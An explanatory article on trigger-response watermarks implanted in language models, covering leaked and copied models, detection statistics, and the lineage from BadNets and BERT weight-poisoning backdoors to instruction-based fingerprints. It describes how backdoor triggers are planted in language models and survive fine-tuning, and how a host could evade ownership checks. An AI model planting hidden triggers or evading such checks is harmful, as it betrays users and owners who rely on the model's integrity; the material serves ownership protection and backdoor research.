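# Trigger-response watermarks implanted in language models by fine-tuning

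## What a trigger-response watermark is and how an owner checks for it

A trigger-response watermark is a secret input (the trigger) paired with an expected output (the response). The owner of a language model implants it by training the finished model a little further on a few such pairs, often ten, so that they can recognise the model later, even in someone else's hands. The model then gives the response when it receives a trigger, and should answer ordinary questions as before. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024), for example, each trigger contains a jumble of characters and the response is always the Japanese word for hedgehog, which an unrelated model is unlikely to produce in reply. If someone else's model does produce it, that model is probably a copy. Most papers call this kind of watermark a fingerprint.

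### Copied models

A developer spends months training a model to produce a file of numbers, the model's weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model, alter it or post it online.

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a large model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the model's prompt format matched that of the French developer Mistral, and its test scores came close to those of GPT-4, then the strongest model. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon said that an employee of an early customer had leaked "a quantised (and watermarked) version" of an old Mistral model. (Quantising means storing the weights at lower precision so the model can run on cheaper machines.) Mensch did not describe the watermark or say that it had helped trace the leak.

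There is much more evidence in the Llama3-V case. Three developers, two of them Stanford undergraduates, released this image-reading model in 2024. In *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, the Hugging Face user pzc163 pointed out that its code and configuration matched those of MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, an open Chinese model, apart from new variable names. OpenBMB, the group behind MiniCPM, then found that Llama3-V's weights ran on MiniCPM's code once its parameter names were changed. OpenBMB also had a better test, because it had trained MiniCPM to read characters on bamboo strips from China's Warring States period, using scans that it had never released. On 1,000 such images, Llama3-V and MiniCPM gave identical answers 87% of the time, while no other pair of models in the comparison ever agreed. MiniCPM made 236 errors and Llama3-V made 194, with 182 in common. According to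 the South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project*, the students apologised and said that the model was no longer online.

The bamboo characters worked as an unplanned watermark because outsiders had never seen the inputs and could not have learned the outputs. An owner who implants a trigger-response watermark creates such a test deliberately.

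In both of these cases the weights were public, but often they are not. The host, the party running the suspect model, may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that takes in text and returns text. According to *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), the owner then cannot see the weights, the token probabilities, the hidden instructions the host puts before each question, the settings for generating text, or any training the host has added.

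A technical slip sometimes reveals which model a service is built on. When the coding company Cursor launched its Composer 2 model in March 2026, it did not mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI. A developer found the model's ID in Cursor's API traffic within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. Moonshot described the use as an authorised commercial partnership in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. But a host concealing unauthorised use would change the ID, and the owner would have only the model's text output to examine.

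### Implanting a pair

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps:

$$p_\theta(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p_\theta(x^i \mid x^{<i})$$

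Here θ stands for the weights and x^{<i} for all the tokens before the i-th. Put a trigger x in front and take the product over the tokens of the response y alone, and the result measures the binding, the learned link between the two:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The same binding can look stronger or weaker from outside, depending on how the host picks tokens. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which the host can sharpen or flatten with a temperature setting. If a response has three tokens, each with probability 0.7 given the ones before, greedy decoding produces it every time, while sampling from the unadjusted probabilities produces it in 0.7³, or about 34%, of attempts. An owner who tests their own copy with greedy decoding can therefore easily overestimate how often the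 response will appear when a host uses sampling.

Supervised fine-tuning is what strengthens the binding. The owner gives the model an input together with the output it ought to produce, computes a loss that is large when the model assigns that output a low probability, and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For a trigger-response pair the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

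The sum runs over the response only, so the model reads the trigger but isn't trained to write it. Russinovich, Cai and Salem (2026) train this way in *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique*, and stop once every trigger produces its response with probability 0.9 or more. *Instructional Fingerprinting* reports that training on the trigger as well as the response did more damage to the model's other abilities, probably because a random trigger is noise that the model has to accommodate. Owners also tend to mix ordinary questions and answers into the training data to preserve the rest of the model's behaviour.

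Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each original weight matrix W, trains two thin matrices B and A, and adds their product to W, so the model runs on W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers; with B and A of width 16, LoRA trains 131,072. An owner can use LoRA to implant a watermark, and a host can use it to adapt a stolen model. The host's adaptation leaves the marked weights unchanged, but it can still weaken the response to the trigger because the model computes with the sum.

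### What the owner can see

In a black-box check, the owner sends the triggers to the suspect model and reads the outputs. Russinovich and colleagues count a match when the output begins with the exact tokens of the response. A host can make this strict test fail without changing the model's weights, for instance by instructing the model to begin every reply with "ANSWER:".

An owner who holds the suspect weights can compute the binding directly, which helps when the binding is weak. If it has dropped from 0.95 to 0.05, it may still be far above that of any unrelated model, but twenty sampled replies would contain one match on average and quite possibly none. The distance between the suspect's weights and the owner's, however, may not show whether the suspect descends from the owner's model. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* reports a trial of this measure on Meta's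 LLaMA2 7B. Eleven models descended from LLaMA2 lay at distances from 0.7 to 189, and three unrelated models lay within that range, between 115 and 145.

Even so, checks with access to the weights have a better record. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this to the weights being stable, while outputs vary from one query to the next. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that several text-based checks got worse as the sampling temperature rose. They argue that long written reasoning adds to the problem, since each sampled step can change the steps that follow. Their experiments covered methods that rely on the natural output patterns of an unmodified model. An implanted trigger-response pair should hold up better, because the owner has trained the model to give one short answer with near certainty, but if the link between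 trigger and response weakens, the answer becomes subject to the same random variation.

### Watermark or fingerprint

In work on language models, "watermark" more often refers to a mark in generated text. A text watermark slightly biases the model's choice of tokens, leaving a statistical trace that a detector can later use to help establish which model wrote the text. A trigger-response watermark helps to establish whether one model descends from another, and it should not affect ordinary output.

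*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* avoids the word "watermark" for this reason and notes in a footnote that the field had used it loosely. Russinovich and colleagues make the same distinction. Wu and colleagues instead use "watermarking" for anything that alters the model, including trigger-response pairs, and "fingerprinting" for finding revealing prompts for a model that nobody has altered. This matches the older usage. According to Xu and colleagues, fingerprinting meant only methods that left the model unchanged until papers on implanted triggers adopted the name. Xu and colleagues call both kinds fingerprinting, "invasive" when the owner changes the weights and "intrinsic" when not. Yang and colleagues follow them and give "model watermarking" as a synonym for the invasive kind. Readers therefore can't tell from the word "fingerprint" in a title whether the owner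 trained anything into the model.

### Fine-tuned copies and distilled copies

The basic measure of a watermark is its success rate, the share of implanted triggers that still draw the expected response. Papers write FSR, for fingerprint success rate. For n pairs and a suspect model M,

$$\text{success rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[M(x_i) = y_i\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With ten pairs, a single test can only move in steps of ten percentage points, so small gaps between methods mean little unless somebody has averaged over many models.

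Persistence is the success rate after someone has fine-tuned the marked model on other data. A watermark that a little extra training removes is of little use, even if it scores 100% at release. Harmlessness is how little the watermark changes the model's scores on ordinary tasks. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* compares scores on 24 such tasks before and after the watermark is implanted. A false positive is an unrelated model that passes the check, and its developer could be wrongly accused of theft.

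Persistence matters for one way of copying a model, further fine-tuning. The host trains the marked weights on new data, so the copy starts out with the binding between trigger and response. The host does not know the triggers, and the new data is very unlikely to contain them, so the training does not target the binding. The binding still wears away as a side effect, because training changes weights that the binding shares with the model's other behavior.

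The other route is distillation, in which the copier sends prompts to the owner's model, collects the answers and trains a separate model, the student, on them. Developers commonly use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, but it can also be used to copy the abilities of someone else's model without stealing a file. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with its Claude models. By Anthropic's count, they drew over 16 million exchanges from Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

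The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so it can inherit only what is in the text it trains on. A fixed secret trigger will almost certainly not be in that text, because ten tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ different strings, far too many for 16 million prompts to cover. The default expectation is therefore that an ordinary trigger-response pair will be copied if a rival steals the weights, but not if it distils the model.

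### How many matches are enough

Russinovich and colleagues use ten triggers and claim ownership at two or more matches. Suppose that an unrelated model gives the expected response to any one trigger with probability q = 0.001, and that the ten outcomes are independent of one another. The number of matches then follows a binomial distribution. The chance of two or more is 1 minus the chance of none and the chance of exactly one:

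$$1 - (1-q)^{10} - 10q(1-q)^{9} = 1 - 0.990045 - 0.009910 \approx 0.000045$$

That is about one unrelated model in 22,000. For a real copy the same formula applies, with q replaced by p, the probability that a trigger still works. At p = 0.9 the owner detects the copy with probability above 0.9999. If further fine-tuning has worn the triggers down to 0.3, detection is still about 0.85. At 0.1 it is about 0.26. Other thresholds give other bargains:

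| Matches needed out of 10 | False positive rate | Detection at p = 0.9 | Detection at p = 0.3 | Detection at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | above 0.9999 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.000045 | above 0.9999 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.00000012 | above 0.9999 | 0.62 | 0.07 |

Requiring a second match cuts false alarms more than two-hundredfold and lowers detection by 12 percentage points at p = 0.3, which seems a good trade. Requiring a third makes more sense for an owner who screens a great many models, because with two matches, checking 1,000 unrelated models carries a 4% chance of falsely flagging at least one. Schemes with thousands of pairs, which arrived in 2025, need a separate bound.

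The 0.001 probability of a chance match is an estimate, and the false positive rate depends heavily on it. Russinovich and colleagues pick each response from a list of 256 by hashing the triggers, but an unmarked model can write anything, so they measured the probability of a match instead of assuming it was 1 in 256. Across four models, before any marking, the expected response had a probability of at most 0.00048. Triggers in natural language gave higher values than random tokens in all four, which makes sense because the list includes replies like "Sure" and "Absolutely". The false positive rate grows roughly with the square of the probability of a chance match, and would be about one in 1,500 if that probability were 1 in 256. Retrying also raises the rate. If the probability is 0.001, an owner who asks a sampled model each trigger 25 times and accepts any hit raises the false positive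 rate to about 2.4%.

The binomial formula assumes that triggers match independently, which may not be true in real models. If all ten triggers share one response, as the hedgehog triggers do, an unrelated model that happens to favor that response could match all ten at once. In the extreme case, the false positive rate equals the single-trigger rate of 0.001, about 22 times the binomial figure. Dependence can also lower the detection rate, because further fine-tuning changes weights that all ten trigger-response pairs depend on. For example, if the average match rate is 0.3 because every trigger works in three copies out of ten and none works in the other seven, the owner detects 30% of copies instead of the 85% calculated from the formula. An owner can check for false positives from shared responses by running the triggers on many unrelated models. Checking for dependence after further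 fine-tuning requires fine-tuning many separate copies and counting the matches in each, because the average doesn't show how matches are distributed among copies.

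## 2018 to 2023: backdoors become ownership marks in small models

The technique behind trigger-response watermarks started as an attack. Training an image classifier could take weeks of computing, so many users paid someone else to do it or downloaded a finished model. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed that a dishonest supplier could train a hidden rule, called a backdoor, into such a model. They trained a classifier for US street signs on ordinary photographs plus some mislabelled ones, in which the sign carried a small sticker such as a yellow Post-it note. The model lost less than 1% of its accuracy on signs without stickers, but it classified a stop sign with the sticker as a speed limit sign.

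Further training did not reliably remove the backdoor. When the three researchers retrained the US model to recognise Swedish signs, the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. This persistence is a risk for a buyer, but an owner needs it to recognise a stolen model.

### A hundred abstract images

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), Adi, Baum and colleagues turned the backdoor into a watermark. They collected 100 abstract images that belonged to no class and assigned each one a class at random. One swirl of colour, for example, was labelled "automobile". They then trained an image classifier on its normal data, adding two of these images to every batch. The marked models gave the assigned class for all 100 images. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, an unmarked model gave the assigned class for 7 of the 100, about what guessing would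 produce. Accuracy on normal photographs was 93.8% with the watermark and 93.4% without.

Adi and colleagues compared including the trigger images from the start of training with adding them to a finished model. Both methods reached 100% success. When the researchers then gave the network a fresh output layer and retrained all its weights, the images included from the start survived well, while the success rate of the late additions fell sharply. They also simulated a thief who adds a second set of 100 images to a marked model. Retraining weakened the thief's set and left the original in place, which favours the true owner in a dispute between two watermarks. The results are less encouraging for owners of language models, who usually add their watermark to a finished model.

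A host may also retrain the model for a different task. The new task usually has different classes, so the host replaces the output layer, which removes the classes assigned to the triggers. Adi and colleagues kept the original output layer and reattached it for the check. This requires access to the suspect model's weights, so the check is no longer black-box. With this method, 72 of the 100 triggers still worked after the CIFAR-10 model was retrained on STL-10, another photograph collection. Only 24 worked after a model trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet was retrained on CIFAR-10.

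Even 24 matches are strong evidence. Because the assigned classes are random, an unrelated model with L classes matches each trigger with probability 1/L, independently of the others, however it classifies the images. By the binomial formula, the chance of 24 or more matches with 1,000 classes is below 10⁻⁴⁸, as is the chance of 72 or more matches with ten classes. Adi and colleagues' formal test would reject both models because it allows only a small share of misses, but an owner could justify requiring far fewer matches.

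Later tests used stronger attacks than fine-tuning. *SoK* (2021), a systematic study of image-classifier watermarks, tried many removal methods on schemes whose designers had claimed they were robust and found that none of the schemes was robust in practice.

### Proving that the triggers came first

Anyone can take a model, find some inputs that it gets wrong and present them as secret triggers. To prevent this, Adi and colleagues used a cryptographic commitment scheme. The owner combines each image and each assigned class with a random string, computes a code from the result, for example with a hash function, and publishes the codes with a timestamp. Nobody can work out the triggers from the codes, and the owner can't later swap in different ones. In a dispute, the owner gives a judge the images, classes and random strings. The judge checks that they match the published codes, that the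 assigned classes are wrong, and that the suspect model outputs those classes.

This procedure reveals the triggers, and a host who learns them can remove them by further training. The owner can therefore implant several sets and reveal one per dispute, up to the number the model can hold without losing accuracy. Adi and colleagues also sketch a zero-knowledge version, in which the owner proves that the triggers work without revealing them, but leave a practical version to future work.

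A commitment proves when someone chose the triggers, but not that only one model responds to them. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) describes an accuser who trains a model on data similar to the victim's and uses it to craft inputs that independently trained models misclassify in the same way. The accuser can commit to these inputs in advance and later falsely claim ownership of a model they had no part in making.

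### From images to text encoders

The language models that most people fine-tuned around 2020 were encoders such as Google's BERT. An encoder converts text into vectors (lists of numbers) instead of writing text. One of these vectors represents the text as a whole. The user adds a small classifier that maps this vector to labels such as "positive" and "negative", and trains the two together on labelled examples. The labels therefore do not exist yet when the owner releases the encoder, a problem that Adi and colleagues did not face.

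Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, solved this problem for an attacker. Their attacker publishes an altered BERT and wants any sentiment classifier built on it to call a review positive whenever it contains a rare string such as "cf". Two losses matter here. The attacker's loss, L_P, is low when texts with the trigger get the attacker's label. The user's loss, L_FT, is the one the user will later reduce by fine-tuning. If η is the learning rate, which sets the size of a training step, the user's first step changes the attacker's loss by approximately

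$$-\eta\, \nabla L_P(\theta)^{T}\, \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)$$

When the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, the attacker's loss goes up, and the backdoor weakens. Kurita and colleagues therefore trained the altered model on a loss that penalises such conflicts, with λ setting the weight of the penalty:

$$L_P(\theta) + \lambda \max\left(0,\; -\nabla L_P(\theta)^{T}\, \nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\right)$$

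They also changed the trigger's embedding, the vector that the model looks up for a token before any other processing. They chose ten words that signal a positive review, averaged their embeddings in a model already fine-tuned for sentiment, and used the average as the starting embedding for "cf". Fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that is rare in the user's data, so this part of the backdoor should last.

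The attacker needs to know the later task but not the user's data. Kurita and colleagues implanted a trigger in one model using film reviews from IMDb, then fine-tuned it, as a user would, on SST-2, another set of film-review sentences. The trigger still made the model label 100% of negative reviews as positive, compared with 14.5% for a model simply trained on mislabelled examples. Spam detection was harder to subvert. Even with the user's exact data, the best attack that left the filter working succeeded 58% of the time.

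The backdoor's survival also depended on how aggressively the user trained. With a learning rate two and a half times higher and smaller batches, the success rate on SST-2 fell to between 50% and 63%. These settings lowered the accuracy of an unaltered BERT by two percentage points, so a host could weaken the backdoor with little loss of accuracy.

### A watermark in a few word embeddings

In *Watermarking Pre-trained Language Models with Backdooring*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2022) turned this attack into an ownership mark and confined it to the embeddings. For each task a host might choose, the owner fine-tunes a copy of BERT on a public dataset. The owner then inserts the trigger into texts from that dataset, gives them the same target label, and trains again, updating only the trigger words' embeddings. The copies share these embeddings, and the training reduces the sum of their losses,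 so the embeddings have to work for every task. The owner then copies the trained embeddings into the original BERT and releases that model. Each embedding has 768 numbers, so with five trigger words the released model differs from the original in 3,840 of its roughly 110 million numbers.

A host can easily find a rare trigger like "cf" by feeding the model each word in its vocabulary and looking for rare words that push it strongly towards one label. Gu and colleagues therefore also tried a combination of common words, "green idea nose elephant joke". They added training texts that contained only some of the five words and kept their true labels, so that the model would respond only to the full set. Most of the five words did not stand out in the vocabulary search, and trying every combination would take far too long.

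The owner still has to know which task the host will use the model for. In the easier setting the owner also has the host's exact dataset, and in the harder one only a substitute. The table gives success rates after fine-tuning in the harder setting, for a BERT model marked for three tasks at once. Gu and colleagues define the success rate as the share of trigger-containing texts that the model assigns the target label.

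| Task and dataset used by the host | Rare trigger words | Five common words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 94% | 80% |
| Inference between sentences (SNLI) | 75% | 98% |
| News topic (20NEWS) | 100% | 72% |

Neither kind of trigger is clearly better. The cost in accuracy was small for sentiment and inference and about two points for news topics.

A watermark made for one task often failed on others. One trained only for sentiment worked on 31% of the inference texts and 9% of the news texts, but one trained only on news topics worked on 96% of the sentiment texts. A watermark could also fail on the dataset it was trained for. On MNLI, a large inference dataset, the success rate for a single-task watermark dropped from nearly 100% to 7% after fine-tuning. Gu and colleagues suggest that MNLI's greater variety of genres leads fine-tuning to a different solution from the one used for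 the watermark, but they did not test this.

### PLMmark and the sentence vector

*PLMmark* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a watermark that can be implanted without choosing a task. The method uses a trigger to move the vector that represents the whole text. If the vector moves far enough from its normal position, almost any classifier placed on top should give a different label.

The owner uses a private cryptographic key to sign a message stating their identity. They hash the signature, divide the result by the size of the vocabulary, and use the remainder to select the first trigger word. They then hash the hash to select the next word, and repeat this until they have six. An authority can verify the signature and derive the same six words, which ties the triggers to a named owner. A forger would have to find words that work as triggers and then construct a signature that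 leads to them, which would require reversing the hash.

Next the owner inserts the triggers into ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles from the WikiText-2 dataset, and trains the encoder with a contrastive loss. This kind of loss draws the vectors of similar items together and pushes those of dissimilar items apart:

$$L = \sum_{i} \frac{-1}{|P(i)|} \sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(v_i \cdot v_p / \tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(v_i \cdot v_a / \tau)}$$

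Here v_i is the vector of text i, P(i) is the set of other texts in the batch with the same trigger, A(i) is the set of all other texts in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates the texts. Texts without a trigger form their own group, and a second loss keeps their vectors close to those of an unmarked encoder to preserve normal performance.

The owner does not know in advance which label a trigger will produce, but can find out by sending the trigger alone. The model maps it to the same region as texts that contain it, so it should get the same label. If the suspect model is a spam filter, for example, the owner might send the trigger and receive "not spam", then insert the trigger into known spam messages and count how many the filter labels "not spam". This check requires labelled examples for the host's task, even though implanting the watermark did not.

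Li and colleagues watermarked BERT and a similar encoder, RoBERTa, then fine-tuned them on five tasks and averaged the results over five runs. They also ran the watermark check on unmarked BERT models.

| Task | Marked BERT | Marked RoBERTa | Unmarked BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two labels (SST-2) | 99.6% | 95.0% | 10.2% |
| Sentiment, five labels (SST-5) | 99.9% | 86.1% | 17.4% |
| Offensive language (Offenseval) | 99.9% | 100.0% | 40.4% |
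| Spam (Lingspam) | 98.8% | 70.1% | 1.0% |
| News topic (AGNews) | 91.8% | 68.4% | 4.7% |

The watermark survived fine-tuning very well in BERT and less evenly in RoBERTa. The last column shows that an unmarked model can also pass when the responses are labels. It passes 40% of the trials on offensive-language detection, because odd words inserted into a polite sentence can make an ordinary classifier call it offensive, or the reverse. Li and colleagues propose setting the threshold for each task 50 percentage points above the unmarked rate. For offensive language that is about 90%, so a marked model could fail the test after its watermark weakens only slightly.

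Both groups continued this work. Gu, Zheng and colleagues also used contrastive learning in *Watermarking PLMs on Classification Tasks by Combining Contrastive Learning with Weight Perturbation* (2023), again for classifiers. Zhao, Hu and colleagues, who include several of PLMmark's developers, warned in *NSmark* (2024) that watermarks for such models remained vulnerable to a linear change of the weights that doesn't affect how the model functions.

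### How the two watermarks compare

*Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* later compared these two methods with its own. Its main table lists about 30% erasure for the 2022 method of Gu and colleagues and none for PLMmark. Training takes 280 minutes for the first, 1,680 minutes for PLMmark, and one minute for the new method.

The minutes are rough estimates of how long each method would take on LLaMA2 13B, a model more than a hundred times the size of BERT. Neither group had published its code, and nobody timed the methods. The paper's appendix gives different totals, 233 and 3,500 minutes. These assume one minute per 60 examples, with 14,000 examples for Gu and colleagues and 210,000 for PLMmark. Both counts start from a version of SST-2 with 7,000 examples, although Li and colleagues implanted their watermark with WikiText-2. The estimates do support the claim that both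 methods would take hours on a large model.

The erasure figures are less useful. The 30% is based on the lowest result in the multi-task tests, 72% for common words on news topics, and most of the other multi-task results were much better. It also omits the drop to 7% on MNLI. PLMmark's 0% comes from comparing two sets of results that Li and colleagues both measured after fine-tuning, so the numbers are identical by construction. A figure from before fine-tuning would be hard to obtain, because an encoder cannot output labels until someone adds a classifier. PLMmark's high success rates after fine-tuning are better evidence that the watermark persists, at least on BERT.

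### Labels, tasks and thousands of examples

All of these methods assume the suspect model is a classifier. With only a few labels, an unrelated model often gives the expected one by chance, so the owner has to test many texts to show that the suspect model does so more often than an unrelated model would. A model that writes text has no fixed set of labels for these methods to target, and short triggers like "green idea nose" worked poorly when *Instructional Fingerprinting* tested them on generative models.

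The owner also has to know the model's task, before release in Gu and colleagues' method and for the ownership check in Li and colleagues'. This is feasible if the host sells a spam filter, but a general chatbot has no single task to draw labelled examples from.

Finally, the methods need a lot of training data. The trigger has to override the surrounding text, so the training examples must include it in many different contexts. *Instructional Fingerprinting* estimates that marking a model for SST-2 alone with the method of Gu and colleagues takes 14,000 examples. Training BERT on that many examples takes little compute, but training a model with 13 billion weights on them takes much more.

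## January 2024: instruction tuning ties the trigger to the response

A newly trained language model only continues text. To make it answer requests, developers fine-tune it on instructions paired with good replies, a step called instruction tuning. In January 2024, *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* showed that a few examples in this format could also watermark a model that writes text. The method requires no knowledge of the model's task and needs at most 60 training examples, whereas the watermarks for BERT needed thousands.

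### One training example

Each example contains a secret string, an instruction that labels it as a fingerprint, and a response. The published version of *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* includes code that builds the string from a pool of 31 fragments: ten phrases in classical Chinese, ten Japanese names of Pokémon characters, and 11 scraps of random tokens, such as "photometryDEFINE". The code draws 8 to 15 of them, joins them and shuffles all the characters. The resulting strings average about a hundred characters, and one of the researchers' strings begins 明葆使顺eee兹W山. The model's owner adds the word FINGERPRINT as the instruction and trains the model to answer ハリネズミ ("hedgehog"). The researchers call this format the simple template.

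The owner has to keep the triggers secret, but the researchers treat the response as public. This would be risky if marked models mentioned hedgehogs unprompted, because a host might notice and look for the cause. To test for this, the researchers had four marked models write 2,000 texts each from an empty prompt. The word "hedgehog" appeared in one of the 8,000 texts.

The strings are very unlikely to appear anywhere else, but their tokens are fairly ordinary. Tokenizers split many Chinese characters into smaller pieces, and the researchers found these pieces in at least some of the datasets they later used for further fine-tuning. Unlike the rare trigger word of Kurita and colleagues, these tokens are not protected by being absent from the host's data. Training changes their embeddings, so the watermark's survival has to depend on the whole sequence not appearing in other text.

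### Sixty examples, one minute

An owner with ten pairs adds five ordinary instructions per pair, each with its normal reply, making 60 examples in total. The ordinary instructions come from Flan, a large public collection of instruction data. They keep the model from producing nonsense in general, which is a risk when the other examples teach it to answer gibberish with "hedgehog". The researchers used the five-to-one ratio throughout and acknowledge that another ratio might work better.

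Training LLaMA2 13B on the full set takes less than a minute on a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. With one pair, the set has only six examples.

### Why an instruction might bind better than a rare word

The idea came from research on attacks. In *Instructions as Backdoors*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023) compared ways of hiding a trigger in the training data of instruction-tuned models, and all five researchers later worked on the watermark. Most of their tests used FLAN-T5, a model that receives a text and an instruction, for example to judge whether a film review is positive. Triggers made of rare words such as "cf" succeeded 17% of the time on average when the attacker put them in the text, and 22% to 23% when they were in the instruction. Replacing the whole instruction raised the average to between 66% and 95%, depending on the replacement.

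One comparison put the same trigger in three positions. The sentence "I watched this 3D movie" averaged 21% in the text, 36% inside the instruction and 66% in place of the instruction. Length can't explain the difference, because the sentence didn't change. The researchers conjecture that instruction-tuned models pay more attention to instructions than to the text that comes with them.

These results carry over to watermarks only in part. The attackers left every training label correct, so the model could learn the labels from the texts with little reliance on the trigger. An owner's response is connected only to the trigger, so fine-tuning pushes the model much harder to learn even a weak one. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also objects that the experiments did not show instructions written by ChatGPT, which had the 95% average, to be more effective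 than other triggers. Their average was higher, but other triggers did better on two of the four datasets. On one of these, where the task was to sort questions by type, a single well-chosen word reached 100%.

The researchers suspect that a few irrelevant tokens are too little to link a watermark's trigger reliably to its response, especially since further fine-tuning can change how the model represents those tokens. A shift in one word's vector may be enough to break a link that depends on that word alone, whereas a trigger with a hundred characters and a recognisable request can still produce the response after some of these cues change. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it, and they leave the question of why instruction-shaped pairs are so hard to forget to future work.

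*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on clean data weakens rare-word triggers. Their success rate fell to 0% in one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and to below 5% in another, LLaMA3.2-1B.

### Training on the response alone

The owner can train the model to write the whole example, trigger included, or only the response. In the first case the loss has two parts:

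$$-\log p(x,y) = -\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{j} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

The first sum covers the trigger x and the second covers the response y. Training on the response alone drops the first sum and leaves the loss for p(y|x).

The researchers began with a loss on p(x,y), because models are known to memorise text from their original training, which uses this kind of loss. (A figure caption says the loss covered only the output, but the text says the main test used the full loss.) The trigger has about a hundred random characters and the response has five, so most of the loss comes from the trigger, even though the owner always supplies it and the model never has to write it.

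Switching from p(x,y) to p(y|x) on LLaMA2 7B did less damage to other abilities and improved persistence. According to the researchers, a model learning p(x,y) has to learn which token follows the first token of the trigger, which follows the first two, and so on. These short prefixes can appear in a host's data with different continuations, and training on that data then overwrites what the model learned. The full trigger will not appear, so nothing in the data directly contradicts the response.

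This explains why a model would forget how to write the trigger, which the owner doesn't need it to do. The response would suffer too only if the two kinds of learning shared weights, so that overwriting one disturbed the other. That seems likely in a network trained on both at once, though the experiments do not establish it.

### Which weights to train

Full fine-tuning is the most direct approach. With the simple template, it taught models the pairs well, but their scores on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, fell sharply.

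The second option, like the earlier watermarks for BERT, updates only the embeddings. The researchers hoped that changing fewer weights would do less damage, but it did more, and models learned fewer of the pairs than with the other methods. They attribute this to the embeddings moving far from their original values, since no other weights could change to fit the pairs.

The third option gives the embeddings some help. Let E be the matrix of embeddings for the tokens in the input, with one row of d numbers per token. The owner adds two thin matrices, A with d rows and B with d columns, and feeds the model

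$$E + EAB$$

in place of E. The product AB works like the added matrices in LoRA, but it acts on the embeddings before any other layer sees them. The owner trains E, A and B together, leaving all the other weights as they were. Before release, the owner removes A and B and keeps them private. The public model therefore consists of slightly changed embeddings and the original remaining layers.

Without A and B, the released model does not give the response even to the exact trigger. The researchers confirmed this for all 11 models in their main test. To check a suspect model, the owner therefore applies the private A and B to its embedding matrix and runs the result through the remaining layers of the owner's released model. If the triggers produce "hedgehog", the suspect's embeddings probably descend from the owner's.

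This makes the adapter hard to erase, because the check ignores everything the host has changed outside the embeddings. LoRA usually leaves the embeddings unchanged, so using it does not weaken the watermark. However, the owner needs the suspect model's weights to run the check, so a host who offers only an API can avoid it.

Even a host who publishes the weights could probably evade the check by reordering the columns of the embedding matrix and making the matching change in every later layer. The model would behave exactly as before, but its embeddings would no longer fit the owner's A, B and remaining layers. An owner who suspected this could try to recover the order by comparing the columns with their own. The researchers tested only ordinary fine-tuning, so their results do not cover a host who deliberately tries to defeat the check.

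### Results on 51 fine-tuned models

The main test covered 11 models with between 6 and 13 billion parameters: two sizes each of LLaMA and LLaMA2, plus Mistral, Amber, Vicuna, RedPajama, Pythia, GPT-J and mT5. The researchers watermarked each model with ten pairs in the simple template. To imitate a host, they then fine-tuned ten of the models separately on each of five public instruction datasets, and Vicuna on a set of 73,000 conversations. This produced 51 fine-tuned models, each trained on between 45,000 and 219,000 examples after watermarking.

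For comparison, they implanted several simpler triggers, including the rare word "cf", part of the common-word trigger of Gu and colleagues, and the word FINGERPRINT without a secret string. The table gives the range of success rates after fine-tuning for all the models except mT5, with each model's rate averaged over its descendants.

| Trigger | Full fine-tuning | Embeddings only | Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
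| "cf" | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| "I watched this 3D movie" | 14–30% | not tested | not tested |
| "green idea nose" | 14–30% | 14–32% | 14–38% |
| FINGERPRINT alone | 32–40% | 28–38% | 68–78% |
| Secret string and FINGERPRINT | 32–44% | 40–48% | 100% |

The exception, mT5, has one part that reads the input and another that writes the output, unlike the other models. It kept 6% for "cf". For the secret string, it kept 78% with full fine-tuning, 76% with embeddings only and 100% with the adapter.

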